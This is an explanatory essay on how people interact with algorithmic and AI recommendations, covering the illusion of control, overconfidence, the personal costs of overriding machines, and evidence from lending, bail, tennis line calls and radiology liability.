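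How much people could adjust the algorithm had little effect on whether they chose it. In a second study, about 70% of participants chose the algorithm when they could adjust it, whether the limit was 2, 5 or 10 points, compared with just under half when they couldn't change it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* also reports that people performed better when they could modify the algorithm, because more of them used it.

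This can help an organisation whose staff reject a useful algorithm, but it also means a designer could get nearly all of the acceptance while giving staff almost no control. The experiment does not establish that participants were under an illusion, because they knew the limit on their adjustments and may simply have wanted some say in the result.

### Settings that do nothing

A setting that does nothing can give people only an illusion of control. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts in their social media feed were. For some people, it reordered the feed at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match what they expected, they often held themselves responsible.

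*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect than the original study, in which a fake slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. In the new experiment, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with no setting, a working popularity slider or a fake one. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points, and the true difference could plausibly have been zero. In case their methods explained the smaller effect, the researchers ran follow-up experiments that were closer to the original and used only regular Twitter users, but the effect was still small.

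Only 28% of the people with the fake slider used it. Among those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. They also seemed to feel no less in control than people who used the working slider. The researchers found little sign that having a slider without using it made people feel more in control, or that clicking was satisfying in itself. This pattern may not carry over from a minute with a Twitter feed to a year in a job, but if it does, an override button that an officer never presses would do little to make the officer feel in control.

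### A taste for deciding

People may also want to make a decision themselves even when they don't believe it will improve the result. Economists have measured how much people will pay to decide for themselves.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) reports an experiment in which participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Participants also estimated how likely each of them was to get it right. Based on these estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions if they had only wanted to maximise their earnings, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up 8–15% of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

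Suppose a correct answer pays $10, and someone thinks they have a 55% chance of getting it right and their partner has a 60% chance. If they bet on themselves, they give up 50 cents on average, by their own estimate. This isn't an illusion of control, because they don't think keeping control makes them more likely to win. Overconfidence can't explain the result either, because the 56.4% already accounts for any exaggerated belief in their own ability.

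*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured how much people value keeping a decision. Participants could make a decision about a risky project themselves or delegate it to a partner, and they stated the least effort from the partner that would make them delegate. At that level of effort, the two options should be equally attractive. The researchers later presented both options as plain lotteries, with the same chances and payoffs but no decision to keep, and asked participants what each lottery was worth to them. On average, participants valued the delegation lottery 16.7% more, which is the extra they had needed to make up for losing the decision.

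How much people want to decide for themselves may depend on the subject. *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty* describes experiments by Heath and Tversky in which people could bet on their own answer to a question or on a random event whose probability matched their stated confidence. They bet on their own answers much more often when they felt confident. But they were right less often than they expected, so the random event was the better bet. A credit officer might similarly be happy to let software handle unfamiliar loans but insist on deciding the kind they feel expert in, even if the software is better at those too.

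Whether people are under an illusion of control or simply have a taste for deciding matters when an organisation tries to change their minds. Suppose the bank shows the officer that none of last year's approvals changed a decision. An officer who was under an illusion might stop asking to approve loans, while one with a taste for deciding would still want to approve them. In the experiments, people gave up some of their own earnings to keep deciding. The bank bears most of the loss when an officer keeps the decision, so an officer may hold on to decisions even more firmly than the participants did.

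### Measuring the gap

An organisation could measure how far people overestimate their part in its decisions:

gap = share of decisions a person believes they determined − share that would have come out differently without them.

Suppose the credit officer handles 100 applications and believes they determined the result of 60. In the bank's records, the final decision differed from the software's recommendation in 6 cases. The gap between the officer's belief and the records is 54 percentage points.

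We can estimate a loan officer's influence by asking what the bank would have done without them, but the answer depends on what "without them" means. If the bank needs someone's approval before it pays out and nobody had been there to give it, no applicant would have got a loan, so the officer would appear to have determined every loan the bank made. It makes more sense to ask what would have happened if the bank had automatically followed the software's recommendations. Comparing the officer with a colleague would instead measure how much it matters which person has the job. It may matter a lot, since Meissner and Keding found that executives who get the same machine advice can make different decisions.

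An officer may be useful even if the gap is large. One who reads every file carefully and agrees with 94 good recommendations might well have stopped a bad one. To find out, the bank could slip 20 wrong recommendations into the officer's work and make sure that none of them takes effect. The officer is a real safeguard if they catch 15 of these, but not if they catch only 2. A gap of zero can also mislead, because the officer might claim to have determined 6 decisions when they actually changed 6 different ones and forgot.

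People can also have more control than they think. When the hotel managers ignored a recommendation, the old price stayed in place, whereas the algorithm would have changed it. A manager who thought they had never got round to deciding those prices would have underestimated their own influence.

### When people underestimate their control

Many experiments on the illusion of control give people no control at all, so participants can't underestimate how much they have. In *Keeping the Illusion of Control under Control*, Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) also studied people who had a lot of control and found that they tended to underestimate it.

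This pattern could arise because people are unsure how much control they have. Suppose they make a cautious guess halfway between the true figure and 50%. An officer who determines 6% of decisions would guess 28%, which is 22 points too high. An officer who determines 90% would guess 70%, which is 20 points too low. Neither error requires a desire to feel powerful. Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, also suggests that imperfect information may explain such mistakes better than bias does. In the earlier example, where the officer claimed 60% of decisions and determined 6%, this uncertainty would account for 22 of the 54 points.

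A manager who told all staff that their control was an illusion would correct some of them but mislead those who do have control. Staff who underestimate their control could be a serious problem for a bank that relies on their vetoes. An officer who thinks objecting is pointless may stop reading the files, even though the bank would have acted on every objection.

### Perceived autonomy with AI support

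People do notice when a machine visibly restricts them. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos that ended in an emergency, such as a low battery or strong wind, and after each one chose an action to save the drone. The screen always showed six actions, but for some participants an AI had greyed out two, four or five of them, always leaving the correct one available.

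Participants with only one available action made more accurate decisions than those with two or more, because that action was always right. But they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and these effects grew over the ten decisions. People with two options felt more autonomous than people with one, even though the AI had already ruled out four of the six actions. A designer could therefore remove most of people's options and still leave them with a sense of choice.

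Among participants who had a real choice, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions. The researchers therefore suggest considering people's motivation when designing AI support. However, repeatedly saving the drone may also make people feel more autonomous. If the AI had sometimes greyed out the correct action, people with only one option could not have recovered from its mistake.

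Faas and colleagues also describe an experiment by de Vreede and colleagues, in which some participants always saw the AI's advice and others decided each time whether to reveal it. Those who always saw it felt less autonomous but performed better, probably because the advice was mostly accurate and people who had to ask for it used it less. An organisation may therefore have to choose between staff who feel autonomous and staff who make better decisions, at least while the machine is usually right.

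Some workers who lose control find a way to get it back. In a case study by Strich and colleagues, cited in *Give Me a Choice*, loan officers mainly entered information into an AI system and told applicants its decision. The officers started to manipulate the information to influence the decisions. A bank that compared its final decisions with the system's recommendations would have found no overrides, and might have concluded that its officers had no influence.

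## How overconfidence shapes the use of machines

The loan officers who manipulated their bank's AI system helped only if they judged applicants better than the system did, and people are often wrong about how good their judgment is. Overconfidence means rating one's performance, rank or precision higher than the facts warrant. It can lead people to override a machine too often. It can also lead them to rely on a machine too much, because someone who is overconfident about work a machine did for them may not check it.

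### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, point out that researchers had used "overconfidence" to mean three different things. Overestimation is thinking you performed better than you did. Overplacement is exaggerating how well you did compared with others. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate.

People who overestimate their own accuracy expect to be right in disagreements with a machine when they will mostly be wrong. In the earlier example of an officer who decides 80% of loan files correctly and software that decides 85% correctly, the officer is right in about 41% of their disagreements. An officer who believes they are right on 90% of files will expect to be right in about 61% of disagreements, so they override the software every time. The bank then gets 80% of its decisions right instead of 85%.

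Overplacement matters when an organisation tells people how a group performs. In the bail study mentioned earlier, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A judge who hears this has good reason to stop overriding, unless they think they belong to the other 10%. If half the judges thought so, at least four in five of that half would be wrong.

Overprecision changes how much weight people give advice. In the earlier example, the officer's typical error was twice the model's, and the best weight on the model's estimate was 0.8. An officer who thinks the two are equally accurate will use a weight of 0.5. Their final estimate is then 15% instead of 18%, and they make a loan they should have refused. With that weight, their typical error is about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 3 for the model alone.

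People can be overconfident in one of the first two ways and underconfident in the other. Moore and Healy found that people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their performance but wrongly believe they did better than others.

This can happen just because people know only a little about their own results and even less about everyone else's. Say people expect to get 12 out of 20 in a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone gets 6. They notice their own difficulties and lower their estimate to 8 for themselves, but only to 10 for others. On an easy quiz where everyone gets 18, they might raise their estimate to 16 for themselves, but only to 14 for others.

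An officer with many difficult files may rank themselves below their colleagues and still override the software too often. On easy files, an officer may accept bad advice because they underestimate their ability to spot it. Overprecision seems more persistent than the other two kinds of overconfidence, so it is probably the one organisations should worry about most.

### Too many overrides

*The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) tested whether overconfidence makes people ignore a useful machine. Participants played lawyers who had to predict whether prospective jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. They saw each juror's age, political party, drinking, religious attendance and attitude to premarital sex. Some could also click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation,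 which got 74% of new cases right.

In the first experiment, people clicked for only 43% of jurors, or 30% if they had practised with feedback. They were right about 65% of the time but put their chance of being right at 76–77% on average. They would have done better by relying only on the juror's attitude to premarital sex.

Afterwards, the researchers asked people how often they had been right about the jurors on whom they disagreed with the equation. In each of these cases, either the person or the equation was right. People who had practised without feedback estimated 61%, but the true figure was about 24%. People with a more positive attitude to statistics looked at the equation much more often, so overconfidence was not the only reason people neglected it.

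Knowing more about a subject can make people less willing to use helpful advice. Sieck and Arkes describe a 1986 experiment in which people guessed which of three baseball players had won an award. The experimenters told them that always picking the player whose team finished highest would be right about 75% of the time. People who knew more about baseball were more confident, used the rule less and did worse. Professionals may behave similarly. In a study by Whitecotton, financial analysts who were more confident before forecasting relied less on a decision aid.

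Understanding how a machine works can also make people overconfident. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues studied a fashion company whose employees decided how many products to send to each store (*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, 2022). The company was Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, according to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. Employees got recommendations for half of the decisions from a simple algorithm, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, and for the other half from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data along with promotions and holidays.

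Employees accepted the complex model's recommendations more often than the simple model's. When the simple model recommended something surprising, they invented an explanation of how it had gone wrong and overruled it, which DeStefano and colleagues call "overconfident troubleshooting". When the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower sales.

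The employees in the study may have overruled the simple algorithm for reasons other than thinking they understood it. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the complex model, which made them more willing to trust it. The overconfidence explanation is based largely on 31 interviews with 14 employees, only 10 of whom made the decisions. Still, employees who overrule an algorithm because they understand it should do better than the algorithm, and these employees did worse.

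Meissner and Keding's study of 140 senior American executives found both too little and too much deference to machines, at least in the researchers' view. As MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* describes, every executive faced the same choice of whether to invest in a new technology, and learned that an AI system had recommended it. Some were willing to invest up to 18% more than others, depending on how they usually made decisions. The researchers considered four decision styles: rational, intuitive-spontaneous, dependent and avoidant. From the responses, they drew three types of AI user:

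- Sceptics want to control the decision themselves and don't follow the AI. They can fall prey to an illusion of control, which makes them too confident in their own judgment.
- Interactors treat the AI's advice as one input among several.
- Delegators largely hand the decision to the AI, which lowers the risk they feel they are taking personally.

The executives' choices had no right answer, so we can't tell from the study which of them were overconfident. A sceptic who refused to invest on an unfamiliar system's advice may have been sensible. The study does suggest that a single campaign to increase or reduce trust in AI would suit only some of a company's executives.

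### Too few checks

Overprecision can also make people accept a machine's mistakes. In the earlier review example, the officer should check a loan whenever its risk of default is above 6.7%. An officer who agrees with the software may feel 95% sure that the loan is sound and skip the check. If the real risk is 12%, the check would have gained the bank 1.6 on average.

Some of that extra certainty may come from the machine. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year and to state their confidence in each prediction. They each made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right on 80% of its predictions, and its average stated confidence was 80.4%. Without its help, participants were right about 64% of the time.

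While people worked with an AI, their confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's, and on average it stayed closer afterwards. Their accuracy did not change. It made no clear difference whether the AI gave advice, acted as an equal partner or made the decision while the person watched.

Most participants started out overconfident but less confident than the AI, so their self-assessment got worse as their confidence moved closer to the AI's. More confident participants were slightly more accurate before they saw the AI, but afterwards there was no clear relationship between confidence and accuracy. Some people who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, so the AI did not simply raise everyone's confidence. A comparison group that never saw an AI would have helped to rule out other explanations, such as practice.

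When the AI acted as an adviser, people rated their confidence in their first answer, then in their final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Their average confidence was 8 points away from the AI's for the first answer and about 3 points away for the final decision. Their final confidence was especially close to the AI's when they agreed with it. An officer who reports being 80% sure may therefore be repeating the software's figure while believing it is their own judgment.

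Borrowed confidence may also make people rely on a machine too little. In the adviser condition, people whose confidence matched their accuracy less well were more likely to reject correct advice and less likely to accept incorrect advice. Li and colleagues think that higher self-confidence made them rely more on their own answers. A machine that expresses high confidence could therefore lead people to override it more often, if they also become more confident in opinions they formed without it.

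A machine's stated confidence is also of little use when it is too high. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' forecasts of share returns were too optimistic and their confidence intervals too narrow. The forecasts extended past trends, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. An executive who adopted both a model's forecast and its confidence interval would be overprecise even without adding any opinion of their own.

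### How people rate their work with AI

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. Participants got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT probably improved their performance, since an earlier sample of 3,543 people averaged 9.5 without help. The improvement may have been smaller than participants thought. They estimated that they would have got 11.6 on their own, which implies a gain of 4.9, while the comparison with the earlier sample suggests a gain of 3.5.

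They also overestimated how they ranked among the participants, putting themselves at about the 69th percentile on average, when the true average has to be close to the 50th. They thought ChatGPT would have got 17.7 questions right by itself, but it averaged 13.7. This suggests that much of their overconfidence came from overrating ChatGPT. They may have assumed that its answers were good and that their own scores must therefore be high.

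Weak performers often overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found no such effect among people using AI once they used a statistical model to account for chance. The lowest scorers did overestimate their scores by more, 4.5 questions compared with 1.7 for the highest scorers. But a gap like this can arise by chance, because bad luck lowers someone's score without lowering their estimate of it.

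Participants who knew more about the technology were more confident but judged their own scores less accurately. Technical training may therefore not prevent over-reliance as some organisations hope, although the study did not test whether training makes people more confident or worse at judging their scores.

The same researchers ran two experiments with about 500 people. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that people overestimated their performance even though they could earn extra money by judging it accurately. Most rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. They often just copied the question into ChatGPT and accepted the answer, which gave them little chance to notice a mistake.

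These experiments used an older version of ChatGPT that got nearly a third of the questions wrong. With a model that got almost everything right, people would have little room to overestimate their scores, but they might find its few mistakes even harder to spot.

Overestimating a quiz score does little harm by itself. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) explains that the same error can matter at work because two people may produce identical work with AI but differ greatly in their ability to find errors in it or manage without the machine. A bank that saw only the finished loan reports couldn't tell which officer would notice when the software was wrong.

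People may not notice their skills weakening when they rely on AI. Fernandes and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT improved students' results in maths practice by 48%, but the same students then did 17% worse than a control group in an exam. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did not recognise that their performance later declined. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds reports of small to moderate declines in how accurately people judge their own thinking when they routinely hand work to AI and rarely evaluate themselves.

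People also misjudge when AI is worth using. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants could use AI for each of four tasks. They used it more often than people's stated preferences predicted, especially on easy tasks, but the researchers found no evidence that it saved time or effort. People who think AI is saving them time have an obvious reason not to lose some of it by checking the results.

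### Remedies

Sieck and Arkes tried four ways to make people's confidence more realistic. Among people who could consult the equation, the table compares those who received each kind of help with those who did not. The figures come from a final round of predictions, which everyone made without feedback.

| Help during or after practice | Jurors for whom people looked at the equation | Confidence minus accuracy |
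|---|---|---|
| The right answer after each juror | 43% without, 30% with | 12 points without, 11 with |
| A graph of their confidence and accuracy | 33% without, 38% with | 7 points without, 6 with |
| Prompts to review disagreements with the equation | 28% without, 44% with | 7 points without, 7 with |
| A graph, followed by questions about it from memory | 48% without, 68% with | 10 points without, 6 with |

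Neither the right answers nor the simple graph made a clear difference. The review prompts got people to look at the equation more often but left them just as overconfident, perhaps because using the equation during practice had made it familiar.

Only the last method clearly reduced overconfidence. After seeing the graph, people had to state their average confidence, their accuracy and how far they should adjust their confidence. This training made them consult the machine more, and their accuracy in the final round was 68%, compared with 64% for people who had not done this. But they still thought they had been right in 54% of their disagreements with the equation, when the true figure was about 20%.

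In Li and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence shifted less towards the AI's when they learned after each prediction whether they were right. Once they were working alone again, the remaining shift was no longer statistically significant. Feedback failed to reduce confidence in the juror experiments, but those experiments tested confidence that people already had in themselves. Organisations often can't provide immediate feedback. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

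Feedback about how people use AI may also help. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports that learners handed less of their thinking to an AI assistant when they got feedback based on their own use of it. The Aalto researchers suggest that AI tools should ask users to explain their reasoning, but their experiments did not test this.

The evidence for group decisions as a remedy is weaker. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends that sceptics, interactors and delegators make decisions together, and that an uninvolved colleague point out problems. Meissner and Keding tested neither idea. Confidence can also spread between people, much as it spreads from AI. Li and colleagues cite research finding that this spread can harm a group's decisions when its members differ greatly in ability. An organisation could reduce the danger by having each member write down an estimate before the discussion.

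MIT Sloan Management Review also recommends telling executives which data the AI used. That could backfire if they behave like Tapestry's employees. But in the demand-forecasting experiment described earlier, a list of the features an algorithm used improved people's predictions. Such a list encourages employees less than a full explanation would to believe they can repair the machine's reasoning.

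### When confidence in an override is justified

Sieck and Arkes see nothing wrong with using confidence to decide whether to follow a machine, as long as the confidence is accurate. They cite a study in which expert bridge players were extremely accurate in judging their chances of making a contract, while less experienced players were overconfident. Bridge gives players a clear result within minutes, and experts have seen thousands of these results. A person's confidence in overriding a machine deserves more trust when they have had similar practice or have information the machine lacks.

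An organisation can check this confidence against the person's record, but it should look only at cases where the person and the software disagreed. Suppose an officer and the software agree on 90 files out of 100 and are right about 88 of them. They disagree on the other ten, and the officer is right about two and the software about eight. The officer could feel proud of being right 90% of the time, but the software alone would have been right 96% of the time.

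When both kinds of mistake do equal harm, overriding the machine helps if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements, but it takes many disagreements to establish that they are. If a stock planner's forecast is closer than the machine's in 24 disagreements out of 40, the planner may just have been lucky, since someone no better than the machine would do at least that well about 13% of the time. If the planner is closer in 120 out of 200, that chance falls to about 0.3%, and the company has good reason to let the planner keep overriding the machine.

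## What overriding costs the person who does it

A stock planner who does better than the machine in 120 of 200 disagreements should keep overriding it, but may stop if every override means filling in a form and explaining it to a manager. Such burdens fall on the person who overrides, and the bank's credit officer could face six kinds.

| Cost | Example at the bank | When the officer bears it |
|---|---|---|
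| Effort | Opening other screens to change the answer | At every override |
| Written justification | A paragraph on why the software is wrong | At every override |
| Audit | A reviewer goes through the file | When the bank picks that override for checking |
| Disapproval | Colleagues think the officer is stubborn | When colleagues find out |
| Discipline | A warning for overriding too often | When the officer passes a limit |
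| Blame or liability | The officer has to answer for a default | When the override turns out badly |

An officer can't avoid the written justification by being right, but one who judges borrowers well will seldom face the blame.

### The extra cost of a failed override

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) develops a theory of the case in the last row of the table. An organisation designs software that recommends either a safe action or a risky one. A person sees the recommendation, combines it with what they already know and chooses. The person and the organisation want to avoid the same mistakes, but the person suffers an extra loss if they go against the recommendation and turn out to be wrong.

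At the bank, refusing someone who would have repaid costs 10, and lending to someone who defaults costs 50. Let D be the officer's extra loss when they lend against a recommendation to refuse and the borrower defaults. The officer then decides in three steps:

1. The officer combines their own information with whatever the recommendation reveals, and arrives at a risk of default p.
2. If the software has not recommended a refusal, the officer uses the usual cut-off and lends if p is below 1/6.
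3. If the software has recommended a refusal, the expected loss is (50 + D)p from lending and 10(1 − p) from refusing, so the officer lends only if p is below 10/(60 + D).

With D = 40, the cut-off falls from 1/6 (16.7%) to 10/(60 + 40), or 10%. An officer who puts the risk at 15% knows that the loan is worth 1 to the bank, but refuses it because a 15% chance of an extra loss of 40 averages 6. The officer also refuses every other applicant whose risk is between 10% and 16.7%. If their risks are evenly spread, the bank gives up an average of 2 on each.

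The officer in this example has not misjudged the applicant. The 15% already reflects the software's recommendation to refuse. The recommendation then changes the decision a second time, by changing what the officer has to lose.

Effort can lower the cut-off as much as blame does, as it did with the pre-filled refusals. A written justification that takes effort worth 4 also brings it down to 10%. But blame deters a confident officer less than effort does. Someone who puts the risk at 2% expects blame worth only 0.8, while the form still takes effort worth 4. If the form took effort worth 10, nobody would ever override. No amount of blame would have that effect, because an officer who was certain of repayment would still override.

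McLaughlin and Spiess also allow for an extra loss when the officer refuses an applicant whom the software approved and who would have repaid. If that extra loss is 10, the cut-off under an "approve" recommendation rises to 20/70, or about 28.6%, and the officer grants a loan with a 25% risk of default, which loses the bank 5 on average. They expect this extra loss to be smaller in practice, because the mistake is harder to see. A defendant in jail, like a rejected borrower, has no chance to prove the decision wrong. Personal losses therefore tend to push people towards caution, and the organisation's records show little of the harm.

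The same extra loss may arise without formal penalties. McLaughlin and Spiess derive it from psychologists' finding that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. They assume that people compare the outcome with what would have happened if they had followed the recommendation.

### How much damage the blame does

As long as the officer's estimates are right, extra blame never improves the bank's results. It can even make a recommendation worse than no recommendation. If the software has no information that the officer lacks, its recommendation to refuse the applicant at 15% adds nothing to what the officer knows, but it still stops the loan.

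The damage can also be small. In one of the paper's examples, the person and the machine each see a different number, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. With the bank's costs of 10 and 50, this example gives the following results.

| Arrangement | Average loss per application |
|---|---|
| Officer alone, or software alone | 4.17 |
| Software recommends "approve" or "refuse", no extra blame | 2.08 |
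| The same, with extra blame of 40 | 2.12 |
| Software may also stay silent, with extra blame of 40 | 1.40 |

The recommendation halves the loss, and the blame barely increases it. Even unlimited blame would raise the loss only to 2.29, because an officer with no fear of blame would override only about one "refuse" in twelve, which leaves few good overrides to suppress. Blame is likely to do more harm where the person often knows something important that the software doesn't, or where the outcome stays uncertain however much anyone knows.

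### Withholding recommendations

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two changes to the software. The simpler one is to reduce how often it gives the recommendation that people are afraid to override. The bank would raise the estimated risk at which the software recommends refusal, even above the level that would be best if the software decided alone.

The other change is to have the software make a recommendation only when it is confident. It might recommend approval below 8%, refusal above 30% and nothing in between. Suppose the software estimates an applicant's risk at 20%, but the officer knows about a recent pay rise and estimates it at 15%. Under the old rule, the software recommends refusal and the officer gives in. Under the new one, the officer has no recommendation to override, so he or she makes the loan and the bank gains 1.

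If the software can stay silent, some policy will always do at least as well as both the officer alone and the software alone. If the software is always silent, the officer decides alone. If it always recommends what it would have chosen, the officer departs from the recommendation only when that seems worthwhile despite the personal disadvantage of overriding, so each departure also benefits the bank on average. The bank can pick whichever policy gives the better result. This argument assumes that the officer's estimates are right, which is a strong assumption given the evidence on overconfidence.

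Silence deserves less credit than the table implies, because some of the gain comes from having three possible messages instead of two, which gives the officer more information. Adding silence would have cut the loss from 2.08 to 1.39 even without any blame. If the software normally shows its full risk estimate, silence removes information, because the officer no longer learns whether the estimate was 9% or 29%. McLaughlin and Spiess find that withholding a narrow range of borderline scores can still help, since these scores give little guidance on what to do. Withholding them would stop helping if managers later looked up the hidden score and blamed the officer for going against it.

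### Recommendations as cover

A recommendation can also relieve people of blame. If the officer takes blame worth 20 for any default, they lend only when the chance of default is below 10/80, or 12.5%, and turn down the applicant whose chance is 15%. If an "approve" from the software removes that blame, the cut-off returns to 1/6 and the officer makes the loan, as the bank wants.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) looked for this effect among bail judges in Kentucky. Court officers phoned a judge within a day of an arrest and described the case, and the judge set bail within minutes. A checklist had already classed each defendant as at low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being rearrested. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The method of calculating risk stayed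 the same.

The recommendation changed judges' decisions even though it followed directly from a risk level they could already hear, which suggests that it did more than inform them. In about 131,000 cases, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Some of the increase came from judges who had not asked for the risk level before the law made them consider it. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off.

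Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that judges took the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature wanted and went along with it. The study can't easily separate the two, but its results make it hard to argue that judges responded only to information about risk.

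Overriding was also very easy, because a judge only had to give the court officer a reason, and "flight risk" was enough. Judges still required money from more than half of the defendants for whom the law recommended against it. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk-assessment reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's result, because a defendant who has to post money may be able to pay it and go home.

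Blame seems to matter more when the public is watching. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before a competitive partisan election, judges who were standing in it became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then went back to normal soon afterwards. More people went to jail before the election, but rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

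### Being corrected in public

Professional tennis offers a cleaner measurement, although there the machine overrules the person. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye would show the whole stadium where the ball had landed. The officials made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, but they knew it might contradict them.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's tennis matches without challenges to 589 that had them. Hawk-Eye recorded the ball in all of them, with an average error of 3.6 mm, so the researchers could also identify mistakes that nobody challenged. Before challenges began, officials wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. That rate rose by 8.6 percentage points afterwards, while the rate of wrong "out"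 calls on balls just inside the line fell by 4.1 points.

A wrong "out" call is more awkward for an umpire to correct than a wrong "in" call. If Hawk-Eye corrects an "in" call, the point is usually settled. But an "out" call stops play, so if it was wrong, the umpire has to decide in front of both players whether to award the point or replay it. Officials seem to have shifted towards the less awkward mistake. They also became more likely to call the next close ball "in" after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call during a match, and less likely to after it reversed an "in" call.

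The tournaments did not introduce challenges at random, and the matches without challenges mostly came earlier. When Almog and colleagues kept only the events they could observe under both systems, the gap between the changes on either side of the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. They also cannot tell whether officials changed their calls because of embarrassment, learning or a wish to avoid arguments. Still, an official had little to gain from claiming that a bad call rested on private information, as a judge or loan officer might, because the ball either touched the line or didn't.

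The study also bears on how organisations value review systems. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful and corrections had no cost of their own, a tournament that assumed officials would go on calling as before would have underestimated how much was worth spending on Hawk-Eye. If a wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, the same assumption would have led it to spend too much.

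### Liability for disagreeing with AI

Doctors who override AI may have to defend themselves before a jury. Legal scholars had mostly worried about doctors who harm patients by following unusual AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected AI advice and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, participants assigned less liability to doctors who accepted the advice than to those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce liability.

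The problem is sharper for radiologists, because the AI may have flagged the spot they dismissed. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked over 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that people thought the radiologist more to blame if AI had found what the radiologist missed. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 72.9% of participants sided against the radiologist when the AI had caught the brain bleed, and 50.0% did when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

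Participants were more forgiving when they learned how often the AI was wrong, according to Penn State. This may be because the error rate shows that even a careful radiologist has to dismiss most of the AI's flags. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a bleed, and the software flags nine of them along with 50 healthy people. Only about 15% of its flags are correct. A juror who doesn't know this sees only that the doctor ignored a correct flag.

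The way a radiologist works also affects the verdict. In a follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the radiologist again dismissed a bleed that the AI had flagged, but the workflow varied. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty. Only 53% thought so when the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Radiologists can therefore reduce their liability by spending time on a second reading, whether or not it helps the patient. Nobody knows whether the second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses something (AJMC, 2026).

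All of these participants judged short hypothetical cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, so the true effect could be much smaller. In some legal systems, court-appointed experts determine liability instead of jurors. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) extended the research to these systems in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, and concluded overall that following AI advice can reduce liability.

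Fear of a lawsuit could change what radiologists do even if juries are lenient. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which over 52% named this fear as a source of stress. It adds that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, which leaves a record of every disagreement that a lawyer could find. But the fear may fade. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, found that some radiologists were slightly wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. They pointed out that they could see the patient's history and earlier images, while the software used only one X-ray. These findings come from interviews with a few radiologists, none of whom described being sued.

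### Targets for agreeing with the machine

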